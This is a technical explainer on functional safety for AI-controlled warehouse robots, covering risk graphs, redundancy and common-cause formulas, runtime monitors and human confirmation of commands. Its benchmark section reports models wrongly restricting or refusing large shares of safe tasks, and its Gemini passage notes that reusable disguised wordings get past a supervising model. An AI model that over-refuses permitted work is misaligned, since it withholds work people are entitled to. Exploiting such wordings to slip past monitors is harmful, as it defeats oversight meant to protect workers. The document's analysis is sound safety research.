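Avoidability depends on five factors: the user's training, the time to escape, the space to escape, how noticeable the danger is and how complex the task is. Assessors grade each factor A or B, and can also give a C for any factor except training and complexity. One C or three Bs mean P2. No C and at most one B mean P1. If there are two Bs and no C, assessors decide case by case. A speed above 1 m/s gets a C, so the warehouse robot, which moves at 1.5 m/s, gets P2 and the required level is e.

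If the manufacturer fits gears that limit the robot to 1 m/s, the time factor improves to B. With trained staff, a simple task and a wide, well-lit aisle, all the other factors are A, so the result is P1 and level d. If untrained temporary workers join, the training factor also drops to B, and someone has to judge the case individually. DGUV accepts only physical limits here because a control component can fail, so a speed limit in the robot's ordinary software would not count.

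Standards for particular machines often specify the required level directly, so the team can skip the graph. According to TÜV Rheinland, ISO 3691-4 requires level d for person detection and brake control, and level b for parking brake control. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s may therefore need only level d where the graph gives e, although level d permits a failure rate ten times higher.

ISO 13849 also lets designers lower the level by one if they can show that a hazardous event is unlikely, using reliability data or the accident history of comparable machines. IFA allows no reduction in its example of a paper-cutting guillotine, which scores S2-F2-P2. Such machines have few accidents, but their safety functions already meet level e, and the good record may well result from those strict controls. A robot steered by a new vision-language-action model has no comparable machines with a long record,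 so its designers would struggle to justify a reduction.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, scores severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4 and controllability from C0 to C3. E4 means that the driving situation takes up more than 10% of operating time. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers or others involved could avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than 90%. If none of the three scores is zero, their sum determines the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). A sum of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while a lower sum requires only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it needs ASIL D, for which the target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour.

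Avoidability and controllability both score a person's ability to escape or intervene, and a better score lowers the required reliability. Designers who overestimate how attentive a driver will be therefore end up with less reliable hardware. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its designers can rarely claim a good controllability score.

### A risk map for the warehouse robot

The map below is for an imaginary site with ten robots, each running 4,000 hours a year. The scores are illustrative judgements. Severity is scored as 1 (no injury), 2 (reversible injury), 3 (irreversible injury) or 4 (death). Likelihood is scored for the whole site as 1 (once in a hundred years or less often), 2 (once in ten years), 3 (yearly), 4 (monthly) or 5 (weekly). "3/4" means severity 3 and likelihood 4. The third column shows the risk graph result for each scenario before any controls.

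| Failure scenario | Before | Risk graph | Main control | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen person: the model overlooks a crouching worker and the robot drives on | 3/4 | S2-F2-P2: e | Laser scanner and safety controller apply the brakes | 3/1 |
| Dropped load: the gripper loses power with a crate at head height | 4/3 | S2-F1-P2: d | Springs keep the gripper closed; crates travel at knee height | 2/2 |
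| Misread instruction: told to clear a table, the arm sweeps an open knife towards a packer | 3/3 | S2-F1-P1: c | Safety controller limits the arm's force and speed | 2/3 |
| Lost network: the robot stops mid-task and someone walks into its outstretched arm | 2/5 | S1-F2-P1: b | Onboard software folds the arm and parks the robot | 1/5 |
| Stale map: the robot drives off a loading dock that the map shows as floor | 4/2 | S2-F1-P2: d | Steel kerb along the edge | 4/1 |
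| Failed brake: worn brakes double the braking distance | 3/2 | S2-F2-P2: e | Second brake; automatic brake test before each shift | 3/1 |
| Unexpected restart: the arm moves while a technician is reaching into it | 3/3 | S2-F1-P2: d | Lockable power switch; restart only from beside the robot | 3/1 |

The team first looks for a control that removes the hazard, such as a kerb, because it does not depend on software or a network connection. Similarly, a mechanical link on the guillotine covers the blade whenever the blade is in its rest position, so IFA requires no safety function for that hazard.

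Engineers have to assess the scanner and the brakes as one system. If 0.2 seconds pass between detection and braking, the robot travels 0.3 metres before the brakes engage and 0.75 metres while it slows, 1.05 metres in all. Worn brakes that halve the deceleration raise the total to 1.8 metres. With a scanner range of 1.2 metres, the robot would then detect the worker correctly but still hit them. TÜV Rheinland points out that an older European standard required person detection only to generate a stop signal, whereas ISO 3691-4 requires the truck to stop before it touches a stationary person.

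The risk map needs a separate row for a person who steps out from between two shelves half a metre ahead of a robot. No scanner can prevent that collision if the robot is moving at full speed, and TÜV Rheinland lists people stepping sideways into the path among the cases outside the standard's scope. The site could slow the robots near gaps in the shelving or close the gaps.

The restart row draws on two requirements of ISO 13849-1. The specification of each safety function must state the conditions for a restart, along with details such as the trigger, the response time and the behaviour when power fails. The standard also requires restrictions on remote access so that nobody can endanger an unnoticed person in the danger zone.

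No row in the risk map relies on the emergency stop as its main control, because that would depend on a bystander who may not be watching. DGUV classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which should still work when the other protective measures have failed or someone has bypassed them.

The team should decide what risk it will accept before looking at the final scores. Suppose it requires likelihood 1 for severities 3 and 4, and likelihood 2 or below for severity 2. Performance level d does not guarantee this for the unseen person. Ten robots together run for 40,000 hours a year, so at 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour the site would have 0.04 a year, or one in 25 years. To reach one in 100 years, the safety function needs a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour or lower. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes every dangerous failure injures someone before anyone notices it.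 Still, it shows why a fleet may need better hardware than a single robot with the same score.

Six of the seven scenarios meet the rule. The misread-instruction scenario does not, because limits on force make a misunderstanding less harmful but no less frequent. The team can still deploy the robots if it narrows their operating domain so that workers choose tasks from a fixed list instead of giving free-form instructions.

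### Where the scores mislead

The risk map keeps severity and likelihood separate because multiplying them would rank the stale map, which could cause a death, below the lost network, a weekly nuisance. After controls, the stale map would score 4 × 1 = 4 and the lost network 1 × 5 = 5. The risk priority number has the same weakness, and in 2019 the car industry's joint FMEA handbook replaced it with a table of priorities.

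A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a category such as low, medium or high to each combination of probability and severity. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks.

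A matrix can even reverse the ranking completely. For example, a two-by-two matrix might measure probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divide each at 0.5. A hazard is rated high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. If more severe hazards are less probable, so that probability = 0.75 − severity, a hazard with severity 0.6 has probability 0.15 and a risk of 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09, and is rated medium. A hazard with severity 0.4 has probability 0.35 and a higher risk of 0.14, but is rated low. Every medium hazard on this line is a smaller risk than every low one, so a team would do better choosing between them at random. According to Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the paper, such negative correlations are quite common. They occur in warehouses, for example, where scraped shelves are much more frequent than deaths.

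Cox also showed that for every risk in the top category to be larger than every risk in the bottom one, no top-category cell may share an edge with a bottom-category cell or lie in the lowest row or column. Many matrices in use break these rules. Part of the same criticism applies to the risk graph in ISO 13849, since frequent bruises that nobody can avoid (S1-F2-P2) and a rare amputation that people can avoid (S2-F1-P1) both lead to level c. This flaw is less harmful in the risk graph because the graph sets a minimum reliability for each safety function and does not decide which hazard gets funding.

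A second difficulty is that nobody has the kind of failure rates for learned models that these standards require. ISO 13849 assumes that a component's failure rate stays constant over its useful life, which is reasonable for relays and chips that fail at random. A neural network's errors depend on its inputs. If it fails to detect a worker in dark overalls behind shrink wrap, it may fail every time, and the failure rate then depends on how often that scene occurs in the warehouse.

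Testing cannot easily show that dangerous failures are rare enough. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, the upper limit for its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/T. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of level d, would therefore take three million hours without one. The ten robots would need 75 years, and a new version of the model could invalidate the result. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that average results can hide rare failures. According to DGUV's article on the 2023 edition, ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. For now, it is sensible to leave the safety functions to an independent channel built from parts with known failure rates.

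The most serious limit of a risk map is that it has no score or control for a scenario nobody has written down. Teams can also list an event and underestimate it, as with the San Francisco blackout that stranded driverless taxis. Incident records help, but they describe past machines. Automated analysis can cover more scenarios, but it helps less with thinking of new ones. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) tested language models from five vendors on STPA and found that their thoroughness differed by more than a factor of three. In the paper's most complete analysis, all 156 unsafe commands had a linked hazard and a constraint. The program created a slot for every combination and derived a constraint from each, so this result is weaker than it looks and does not show that the list of commands and hazards was complete.

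### What surveys and benchmarks contribute

Recent surveys are most useful as checklists. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers to list threats and their real-world dangers at each stage, from perception to agents with memory and tools. A warehouse team could go through the list and ask what each threat, such as a corrupted memory or a jammed sensor, would do in its aisles. The survey concentrates on attacks, so it gives little coverage to mechanical faults such as worn brakes. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) covers 121 studies of humanoids, most of which dealt with physical safety, with less on cybersecurity and standards.

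Feng and colleagues propose a severity scale that suits AI-driven machines better than one based on injury alone. It runs from a data anomaly without physical effects, through limited unintended motion that normal control or a manual override can stop, to severe injury or death. They recommend reporting the worst consequence that testers can reproduce and labelling projected consequences separately, so a near miss counts as evidence.

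Benchmarks test whether a model recognises a hazard and chooses a suitable response. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,632 tasks in 844 visual scenarios. A model could proceed, refuse, ask for clarification or proceed under constraints. In the 540 tasks that followed a robot's work over several images, it could also recover by itself or call for a person. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right response, identified any hazard and proposed a workable action.

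The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, got 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones completely right. It never agreed to a harmful request, but it wrongly restricted or declined 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks. On the longer tasks that called for constraints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still proposed inadequate handling in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the risk correctly.

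These percentages cannot serve as likelihoods in a risk map. Cui and colleagues used generated video and deliberately selected hazardous situations, so their results do not indicate how often a robot would err in an ordinary week. Simulated tests have a similar problem. Feng and colleagues note that simulators commonly assume calibrated sensors and fixed delays, and that resetting the scene after a failure can be mistaken for recovery. A real warehouse cannot be reset this way, so someone has to pick up a dropped crate.

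Other researchers check for hazards while the robot is working. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) has a language model examine each command before execution. The model checks the task, the surroundings and the user each for four kinds of hazard (physical, psychological, operational and consequential), making twelve small analyses per command. *EMBGuard* (2026) uses a separate, fairly small model that looks at the scene and one proposed action and explains any danger. It performed about as well as the much larger GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) finds vision-language models promising as early-warning monitors, but the best configuration depends on whether the user wants accuracy, reliable confidence estimates or a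 timely warning.

Unlike a fixed map, such checks could catch a scenario the team never listed. But they are learned models without known failure rates, so they cannot replace the scanner in the first row. Training them to be cautious can also make them too restrictive. When Cui and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 safety examples, its score on single images rose from 37.3% to 52.2%. In the longer tasks, however, it wrongly restricted 71.9% of the safe cases, up from 47.4%, and it more often called for a person when the robot could have recovered by itself. In the warehouse, a supervisor would then answer needless calls all day and might respond more slowly to a necessary one.

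## Single-point failures and independent safety channels

If a warehouse robot relies only on a laser scanner to stop for people, a scanner fault is a single-point failure. How much a second channel would help depends mainly on what it shares with the first.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down when the wings seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

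Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, probably because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. MCAS kept acting on that reading, although the right sensor was working, and the crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control. On 10 March 2019, a false reading from one sensor also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

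According to the Indonesian report, Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". That rating did not require a failure mode and effects analysis or a fault tree. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing had thus used an optimistic estimate of pilots' reactions to justify a design with a single-point failure.

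Since the redesign that US regulators approved in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. That is enough for MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without it. A walking humanoid can't switch off its balance control when two sensors disagree, so it may need a third to identify the faulty one.

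### What a second channel buys

Engineers rate a seldom-used safety function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when someone needs it. Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices, and T the time between the tests that would reveal them. A channel fails between two tests with a probability of about λT. On average the failure occurs halfway through the interval, so the channel is out of action for the remaining half:

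PFD (one channel) = λT / 2

If either of two independent channels can stop the machine, the probability that both fail in the same interval is about (λT)². When both fail, the second failure comes, on average, two thirds of the way through the interval, leaving the machine unprotected for the last third. The machine is therefore unprotected for an average of about (λT)² / 3 of the time.

Real channels are seldom fully independent. A common-cause failure is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts at once, and β is the share of a channel's failures that have such a cause. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give this approximation:

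PFD (two channels) = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The added term βλT / 2 has the same form as the single-channel formula because two channels that fail together protect no better than one.

Suppose λ is 10⁻⁶ per hour, β is 5%, and a technician tests the channels once a year (every 8,760 hours). One channel has a PFD of 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³. For two channels, separate failures contribute 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and common causes 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. Adding the second channel therefore reduces the PFD about 18-fold, compared with about 170-fold if the channels were fully independent.

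If each of the site's ten robots needed the safety function once a year, a single-channel system would fail when needed about once in 23 years, and a two-channel system about once in 410 years.

Common causes account for nine tenths of the remaining risk in this example, so adding channels would help little. The gain cannot exceed 1/β, here 20, for any number of channels, and a third identical channel would raise it only from 18 to just under 20. Reducing β to 1% would raise the gain to 64 with two channels. Testing more often is also effective. Testing a single channel monthly gives a PFD of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴, not much worse than testing two channels yearly.

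Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* that the formulas assume identical channels with constant failure rates. The full versions in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) also include repair times and failures that the system detects itself. PFD suits functions needed about once a year or less. The robot's person detection has to work many times a day, so the risk map used dangerous failures per hour instead. Common-cause failures limit the benefit of redundancy there in much the same way.

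Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, warn that uncritical calculations can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures. They recommend using the results to compare designs, so the 18-fold gain is a reason to prefer two channels but a poor forecast of how often a particular robot will fail to stop.

### Where β comes from

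Rausand and Lundteigen divide a common cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several parts to the root cause. Suppose the warehouse robot has two scanners at the same height, behind the same type of window. If cardboard dust clouds both windows, the dust is the root cause and the shared mounting position is the coupling factor. Cleaning the aisle would reduce the dust, while moving one scanner higher would weaken the coupling. Other coupling factors include shared software, maintenance staff and written procedures. A technician who misreads the calibration instructions will probably set both scanners wrongly. Coupling can also lie outside the machine, as when a whole fleet depends on one server.

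Designers usually estimate β with a checklist. The IEC 61508 checklist has 37 questions and gives a β of 0.5 to 5% for the logic and 1 to 10% for sensors and for the parts that carry out the action, such as valves or brakes. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary.

Field data point to higher values of β. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and suggested a β of 11 to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5 to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. For gas detectors, the figure rose from 7% to 15%. In the example above, a β of 15% would cut the gain from a second channel to about 6.5-fold.

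The study compared assumptions with maintenance records and found the assumptions too favourable. However, it covered offshore valves and gas detectors, which are unlike warehouse scanners, and the results varied greatly between installations, some of which had no common-cause failures in certain equipment groups. Designers of a new robot have no such records, so they should be able to name the differences between two channels before they claim a β of 5%.

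### Software in place of interlocks: the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and three of them died from the effects. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam or with X-rays. X-rays needed a beam current about a hundred times higher, and a turntable moved a metal target and a filter into the beam's path. Without the target and filter in place, the full current would deliver a huge dose to a small spot. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied on software for much of this protection.

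In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly corrected it to "e" for electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and missed edits made during that time, so the settings no longer matched each other. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator, who was used to frequent harmless error messages, pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. A different error caused the January 1987 accident. A counter that could hold only 256 values returned to zero at regular intervals, and whenever it did, the software skipped a check of the turntable's position.

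The editing fault that caused fatal overdoses in the Therac-25, which had no independent safety channel, had also existed in the Therac-20. At a teaching hospital in Chicago, students' unusual entries sometimes blew the Therac-20's fuses, but its independent hardware circuits prevented overdoses.

The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ for the computer selecting the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for such numbers. The analysis correctly assumed that software does not wear out, but the fault was present from delivery, and fast typing was enough to expose it. The later corrections included a hardware circuit that shuts the beam off after a single bad pulse.

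### Keeping the learned model out of the safety channel

Investigators could read the Therac-25's code and find the mistake, but nobody can do that with a vision-language-action model. A common design therefore has a much simpler system supervise the learned model.

Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller for dangerous situations, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned model proposes movements, but they reach the motors only while the monitor allows it. The safe controller only has to bring the robot to a safe state or keep it there, so it doesn't need to be able to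 deliver a crate.

On the warehouse robot, the monitor could check three quantities many times a second: speed, the force in the arm and gripper, and position relative to forbidden zones such as the edge of the loading dock. The speed limit follows from the stopping distance. If the scanner measures a free distance s, the braking delay is t and the deceleration a, the highest safe speed is

v = a · (√(t² + 2s/a) − t)

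With t = 0.2 seconds and a = 1.5 m/s², the robot may travel at its full 1.5 m/s when 1.05 metres are free, but only at 0.96 m/s when half a metre is free. If the model commands a higher speed, the monitor hands control to the fallback controller, which slows the robot and, if necessary, stops it. Because the monitor does not need to work out why the model commanded it, its code can be short enough for engineers to verify completely.

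The monitor has to switch while the fallback controller can still prevent the harm. Control engineers call the set of states where this is possible the region of attraction, and a cautious estimate of it reduces performance. If the designers allow for a tall, unstable load and certify the fallback for braking at only 0.75 m/s², the speed limit with 1.05 metres free drops from 1.5 to 1.1 m/s, even when the robot is empty.

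In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by calculating the region for the current situation and choosing among several safe controllers. Their design kept a mobile robot safe despite injected faults and the errors of a controller trained by imitation. They note that the main alternative, a filter that corrects each command instead of switching controllers, can cause chattering, a rapid back-and-forth in the commands.

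The main attraction for developers is that they could replace the learned model every few weeks without repeating the safety argument, because that argument rests on the monitor. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this holds only under certain conditions, which a widely used certification pattern violates. In a warehouse, for example, tests might show that the monitor catches every mistake the current model makes, but a new model may make different ones. Engineers need to show that the fallback works from every condition in which the monitor might trigger it, whatever movement the model requested.

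A monitor of this kind also cannot identify what the robot is holding. A knife moving slowly, with little force and inside the permitted zone, satisfies all three limits. Only a system that can interpret the scene could recognise that the knife should not be near a packer's hand, and at present that means another learned model.

### How Google DeepMind and NVIDIA divide the work

Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have both published descriptions of how they combine learned models with conventional safety engineering. These are the companies' own accounts.

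Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* groups its safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The semantic layer concerns the meaning of an action, such as handing a child a pill. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), written for users of a model that runs on the robot itself, recommends a reasoning model for semantic safety, low-level controllers for collision-free motion, balance and force, and functional safety mechanisms designed for the particular hardware. The developers evaluated the on-device model mainly on standing two-armed robots, so a mobile robot like the one in the warehouse falls outside their assessment.

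According to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the reasoning model can also halt a humanoid when a person is nearby and resume work once the area is clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls stopping for people a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. But a demonstration doesn't establish how often the model fails to stop, and Google DeepMind described the same ability in an earlier version as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The automatic restart adds another risk, since a model that fails to detect a crouching worker would also classify the area as clear.

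Google DeepMind is fairly open about these limits. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company's official description of the model, prohibits safety-critical uses, such as those in healthcare and transport. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced safety tests for such models, lists gaps that developers must close before AI systems can meet IEC 61508 and ISO 13849-1.

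The semantic layer has improved quickly. Infobae reports that DeepMind's supervising model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 99.5% of disguised unsafe requests in the company's test, against 82% for the earlier model used as a baseline. The remaining 0.5% is not comparable to the PFD of the single channel in the example above, though the two figures are close. Hardware fails at random, whereas someone who finds a wording that works can reuse it on every robot that runs the same model.

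*Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* describes Halos as a complete safety system, from the chip to the software. Its computer, IGX Thor, contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clocks and connections that is physically isolated from the main processor. In one configuration, the software also divides the main computer into two virtual machines, one for AI and one for safety-critical functions. Cameras mounted around the site can extend what the robot perceives, which might help it detect a worker stepping out from between two shelves. Agility is building Halos into the person-detection system of its humanoid robot, Digit.

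These separations remove several coupling factors, especially shared power and clocks, but others remain. Both virtual machines depend on the software layer that separates them, and the site cameras depend on a link to the robot. NVIDIA rates the safety island as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508. That rating applies only to the component, so a robot that uses it can still fall short of SIL 3 if its brakes are weak or a sensor is poorly placed.

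DeepMind recommends conventional functional safety underneath its models, while NVIDIA argues that traditional safety was built for structured environments and that "AI-driven safety is the key" once robots leave their cages. NVIDIA's approach makes AI perception part of the safety function. There is a good argument for this, since a laser scanner that looks along the floor can miss a person leaning over a table into the path of the arm. But the failure rate of AI perception is unknown, so for now it should only be able to trigger additional stops, and the scanner should still be able to stop the robot whatever the AI detects.

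### What added channels cost

Adding channels that can each trigger a shutdown increases false stops, a trade-off that *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* notes for two channels. Designers can reduce false stops by requiring channels to agree, but then a single failed channel may prevent a necessary stop. The table uses the earlier values of λ, T and β and assumes that one channel causes 40 brief false stops a year across the site and that 5% of them also have a common cause.

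| Arrangement | Formula for PFD | PFD | False stops a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | λT/2 | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 40 |
| Two, either can stop the robot | ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 78 |
| Two, both must agree | (1−β)λT + βλT/2 | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | about 2 |
| Three, any two can stop the robot | ((1−β)λT)² + βλT/2 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | about 2 |

Two channels that must agree before a safety system acts protect people only half as well as one channel. Designers typically choose this arrangement to reduce false trips, according to exida, a functional safety company. It suits functions that are dangerous when they activate unnecessarily, which is why the redesigned MCAS requires its two sensors to agree. For a protective stop, the dangerous error is a failure to act. Three channels with a two-out-of-three vote keep most of the protection and avoid nearly all the false stops, but the site has to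 buy, calibrate and test a third channel.

False stops are also a safety problem because they give workers a motive to tape over the scanner. If two channels sense through the same window, the same tape can defeat both.

The objection that extra channels add complexity is harder to answer with a formula. Each channel adds wiring, settings and maintenance, and the part that compares the channels can itself become a single-point failure. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid using different types of equipment side by side, because the variety adds complexity and makes maintenance mistakes more likely. This is a sound argument against elaborate safety systems, but a weaker one against a monitor that checks three numbers and can only slow or stop the robot.

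The most serious objection is that channels can share software faults. Two identical copies of a program give the same wrong answer to the same input. For such a fault β is 100%, and the formula for two channels reduces to the single-channel value, λT/2. According to *GURU*, these faults have been the dominant common-cause concern in nuclear power's experience with digital controls, and the established defence is design diversity, meaning channels that work in different ways.

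Separate programming teams provide less diversity than one might expect. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers found the same parts of the problem difficult. Two vision models trained on similar pictures may well share blind spots too.

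A robot's main model and the second model that checks it may share a camera. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports tests in which Robocurve found that robots exceeded an accepted risk threshold 27% of the time. When the researchers blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88%. A second model using the same blurred images might not detect the problem. A laser scanner measures distance with its own light, so neither a smeared camera lens nor a gap in the training images affects it, although thick cardboard dust could still obstruct both the scanner and the camera.

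## Confirming critical commands

A laser scanner can make the warehouse robot brake in front of a person, but it can't detect whether the robot is holding the right crate or taking it to the right place. Designers can require a person to confirm critical commands as a further check. This takes time, and people who approve many commands tend to stop reading them.

### Choosing the commands

Five properties make a command a candidate for confirmation:

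- Nobody can undo the result. The robot can return a crate to its shelf, but not one that it has tipped into a waste compactor.
- The command involves a lot of energy. At full speed the 150 kg robot has a kinetic energy of ½ × 150 × 1.5², or about 170 joules. A 15 kg crate raised to two metres stores about 290 joules, so a lift can be more dangerous than a drive.
- Somebody is within reach of the machine or its load.
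- The command takes the machine outside its operating domain, where nobody has tested it.
- The command disables a safeguard. Muting the scanner hurts nobody at that moment, but it makes every later movement more dangerous until someone switches the scanner back on.

Anthropic uses a similar list for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the default rules cover irreversible deletions, switching off logs, sending data to untrusted places and skipping safety checks. An automatic check applies these rules to what a command would do, not to its wording, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the check examines the script's contents.

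A robot needs the same treatment, because the effect of a movement depends on the robot's surroundings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that an agent may struggle to tell which of its actions are consequential. It is therefore safer to define critical commands by conditions that sensors can measure, such as the height of the load or the presence of a person in the zone, than to let the model decide which commands are critical.

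### When a confirmation is worth its cost

A confirmation pays when

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the command is wrong, q the probability that the confirmer notices and blocks it, L the loss if it goes ahead, and c the cost of asking, including the delay.

Suppose the robot is about to lift a crate over an aisle where somebody is working. One such lift in 2,000 is wrong, and a wrong lift causes an average loss of €20,000, so the expected loss per lift, p × L, is €10. Asking a supervisor to confirm the lift takes about a minute and a half of their time, which costs €1. Confirmation therefore saves money only if the supervisor catches more than 10% of the wrong lifts.

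Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of permission prompts for software in which people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the supervisor did equally well, a confirmation would prevent an average loss of €1.70 at the start of the shift but only €0.50 later, when it would no longer be worth requesting for the same kind of lift.

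The site can avoid this by asking for confirmation less often. Suppose the robots make 400 lifts a day. 40 are over people, and the other 360 carry an expected loss of €0.10 each. The figures in the table are for a supervisor who catches 17% of wrong lifts in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, with the lifts over people spread evenly through the day.

| | Ask about all 400 lifts | Ask only about the 40 risky lifts |
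|---|---|---|
| Average q | 6.5% | 17% |
| Loss prevented per day | €28 | €68 |
| Cost of asking per day | €400 | €40 |

With a tenth of the prompts, the supervisor prevents more than twice the loss.

The formula leaves out the cost of correct commands that a confirmer wrongly refuses. It can also give a false sense of security, because it shows whether a confirmation is better than none but not whether the remaining risk, p × (1 − q) × L, is acceptable. If a wrong lift could kill someone and the site put the loss at €2 million, p × L would be €1,000, and asking for confirmation would be worth the cost even if the supervisor caught only one wrong lift in 500 and let the other 499 go ahead. For such a lift, the site needs a stronger control, such as a barrier that keeps people out of the aisle.

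### Mechanisms

Power companies use a procedure called select-before-operate to switch circuit breakers remotely. In DNP3, a common protocol for this purpose, the control centre sends a "select" message that names the breaker and the action. The substation checks the message, sends a copy back and starts a timer. The control centre compares the copy with the original and then sends an "operate" message with the same details. The substation switches the breaker only if the two messages match and the second arrives before the timer runs out.

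This procedure catches transmission errors. It catches a poor choice of breaker only if a person checks the selection before the second message is sent, and some control systems send both messages automatically. It also does little to stop an intruder who controls an operator's workstation. In December 2015, attackers took over operators' workstations in Ukraine, opened breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

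Spacecraft controllers use arm-then-execute for commands such as firing an explosive bolt. An "arm" command connects the circuit, the spacecraft reports which circuit is armed, and the controllers send "execute" if the report is correct. This prevents a single corrupted or mistaken command from firing the bolt. For a spacecraft at Mars, waiting for the report adds about 6 to 44 minutes, because a radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way.

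Two-hand controls are common on presses. The operator has to push two buttons within half a second of each other and hold them down while the press closes. Releasing either button stops the movement, and the operator must release both before starting another cycle. The buttons have to be far enough from the danger zone that the operator can't let go and reach it before the machine stops. ISO 13855 gives this distance as 1,600 mm for every second of stopping time plus 250 mm, so a press that stops in 0.3 seconds needs 730 mm.

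A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act. In the launch centres for American Minuteman missiles, the controls are too far apart for one officer to turn. If two people each noticed 17% of wrong commands independently, together they would catch 31% (1 − 0.83²). They would catch fewer if the second person heard the first one's conclusion before looking.

In a read-back, the receiver repeats an instruction so that the sender can check it for mistakes, as when a pilot repeats the altitude an air traffic controller has assigned. A robot steered by a language model could do something similar. When told to "take the blue crate", it could outline the chosen crate on the camera image to show which object it is going to pick up. Repeating the command word for word would show only that the robot had heard it correctly.

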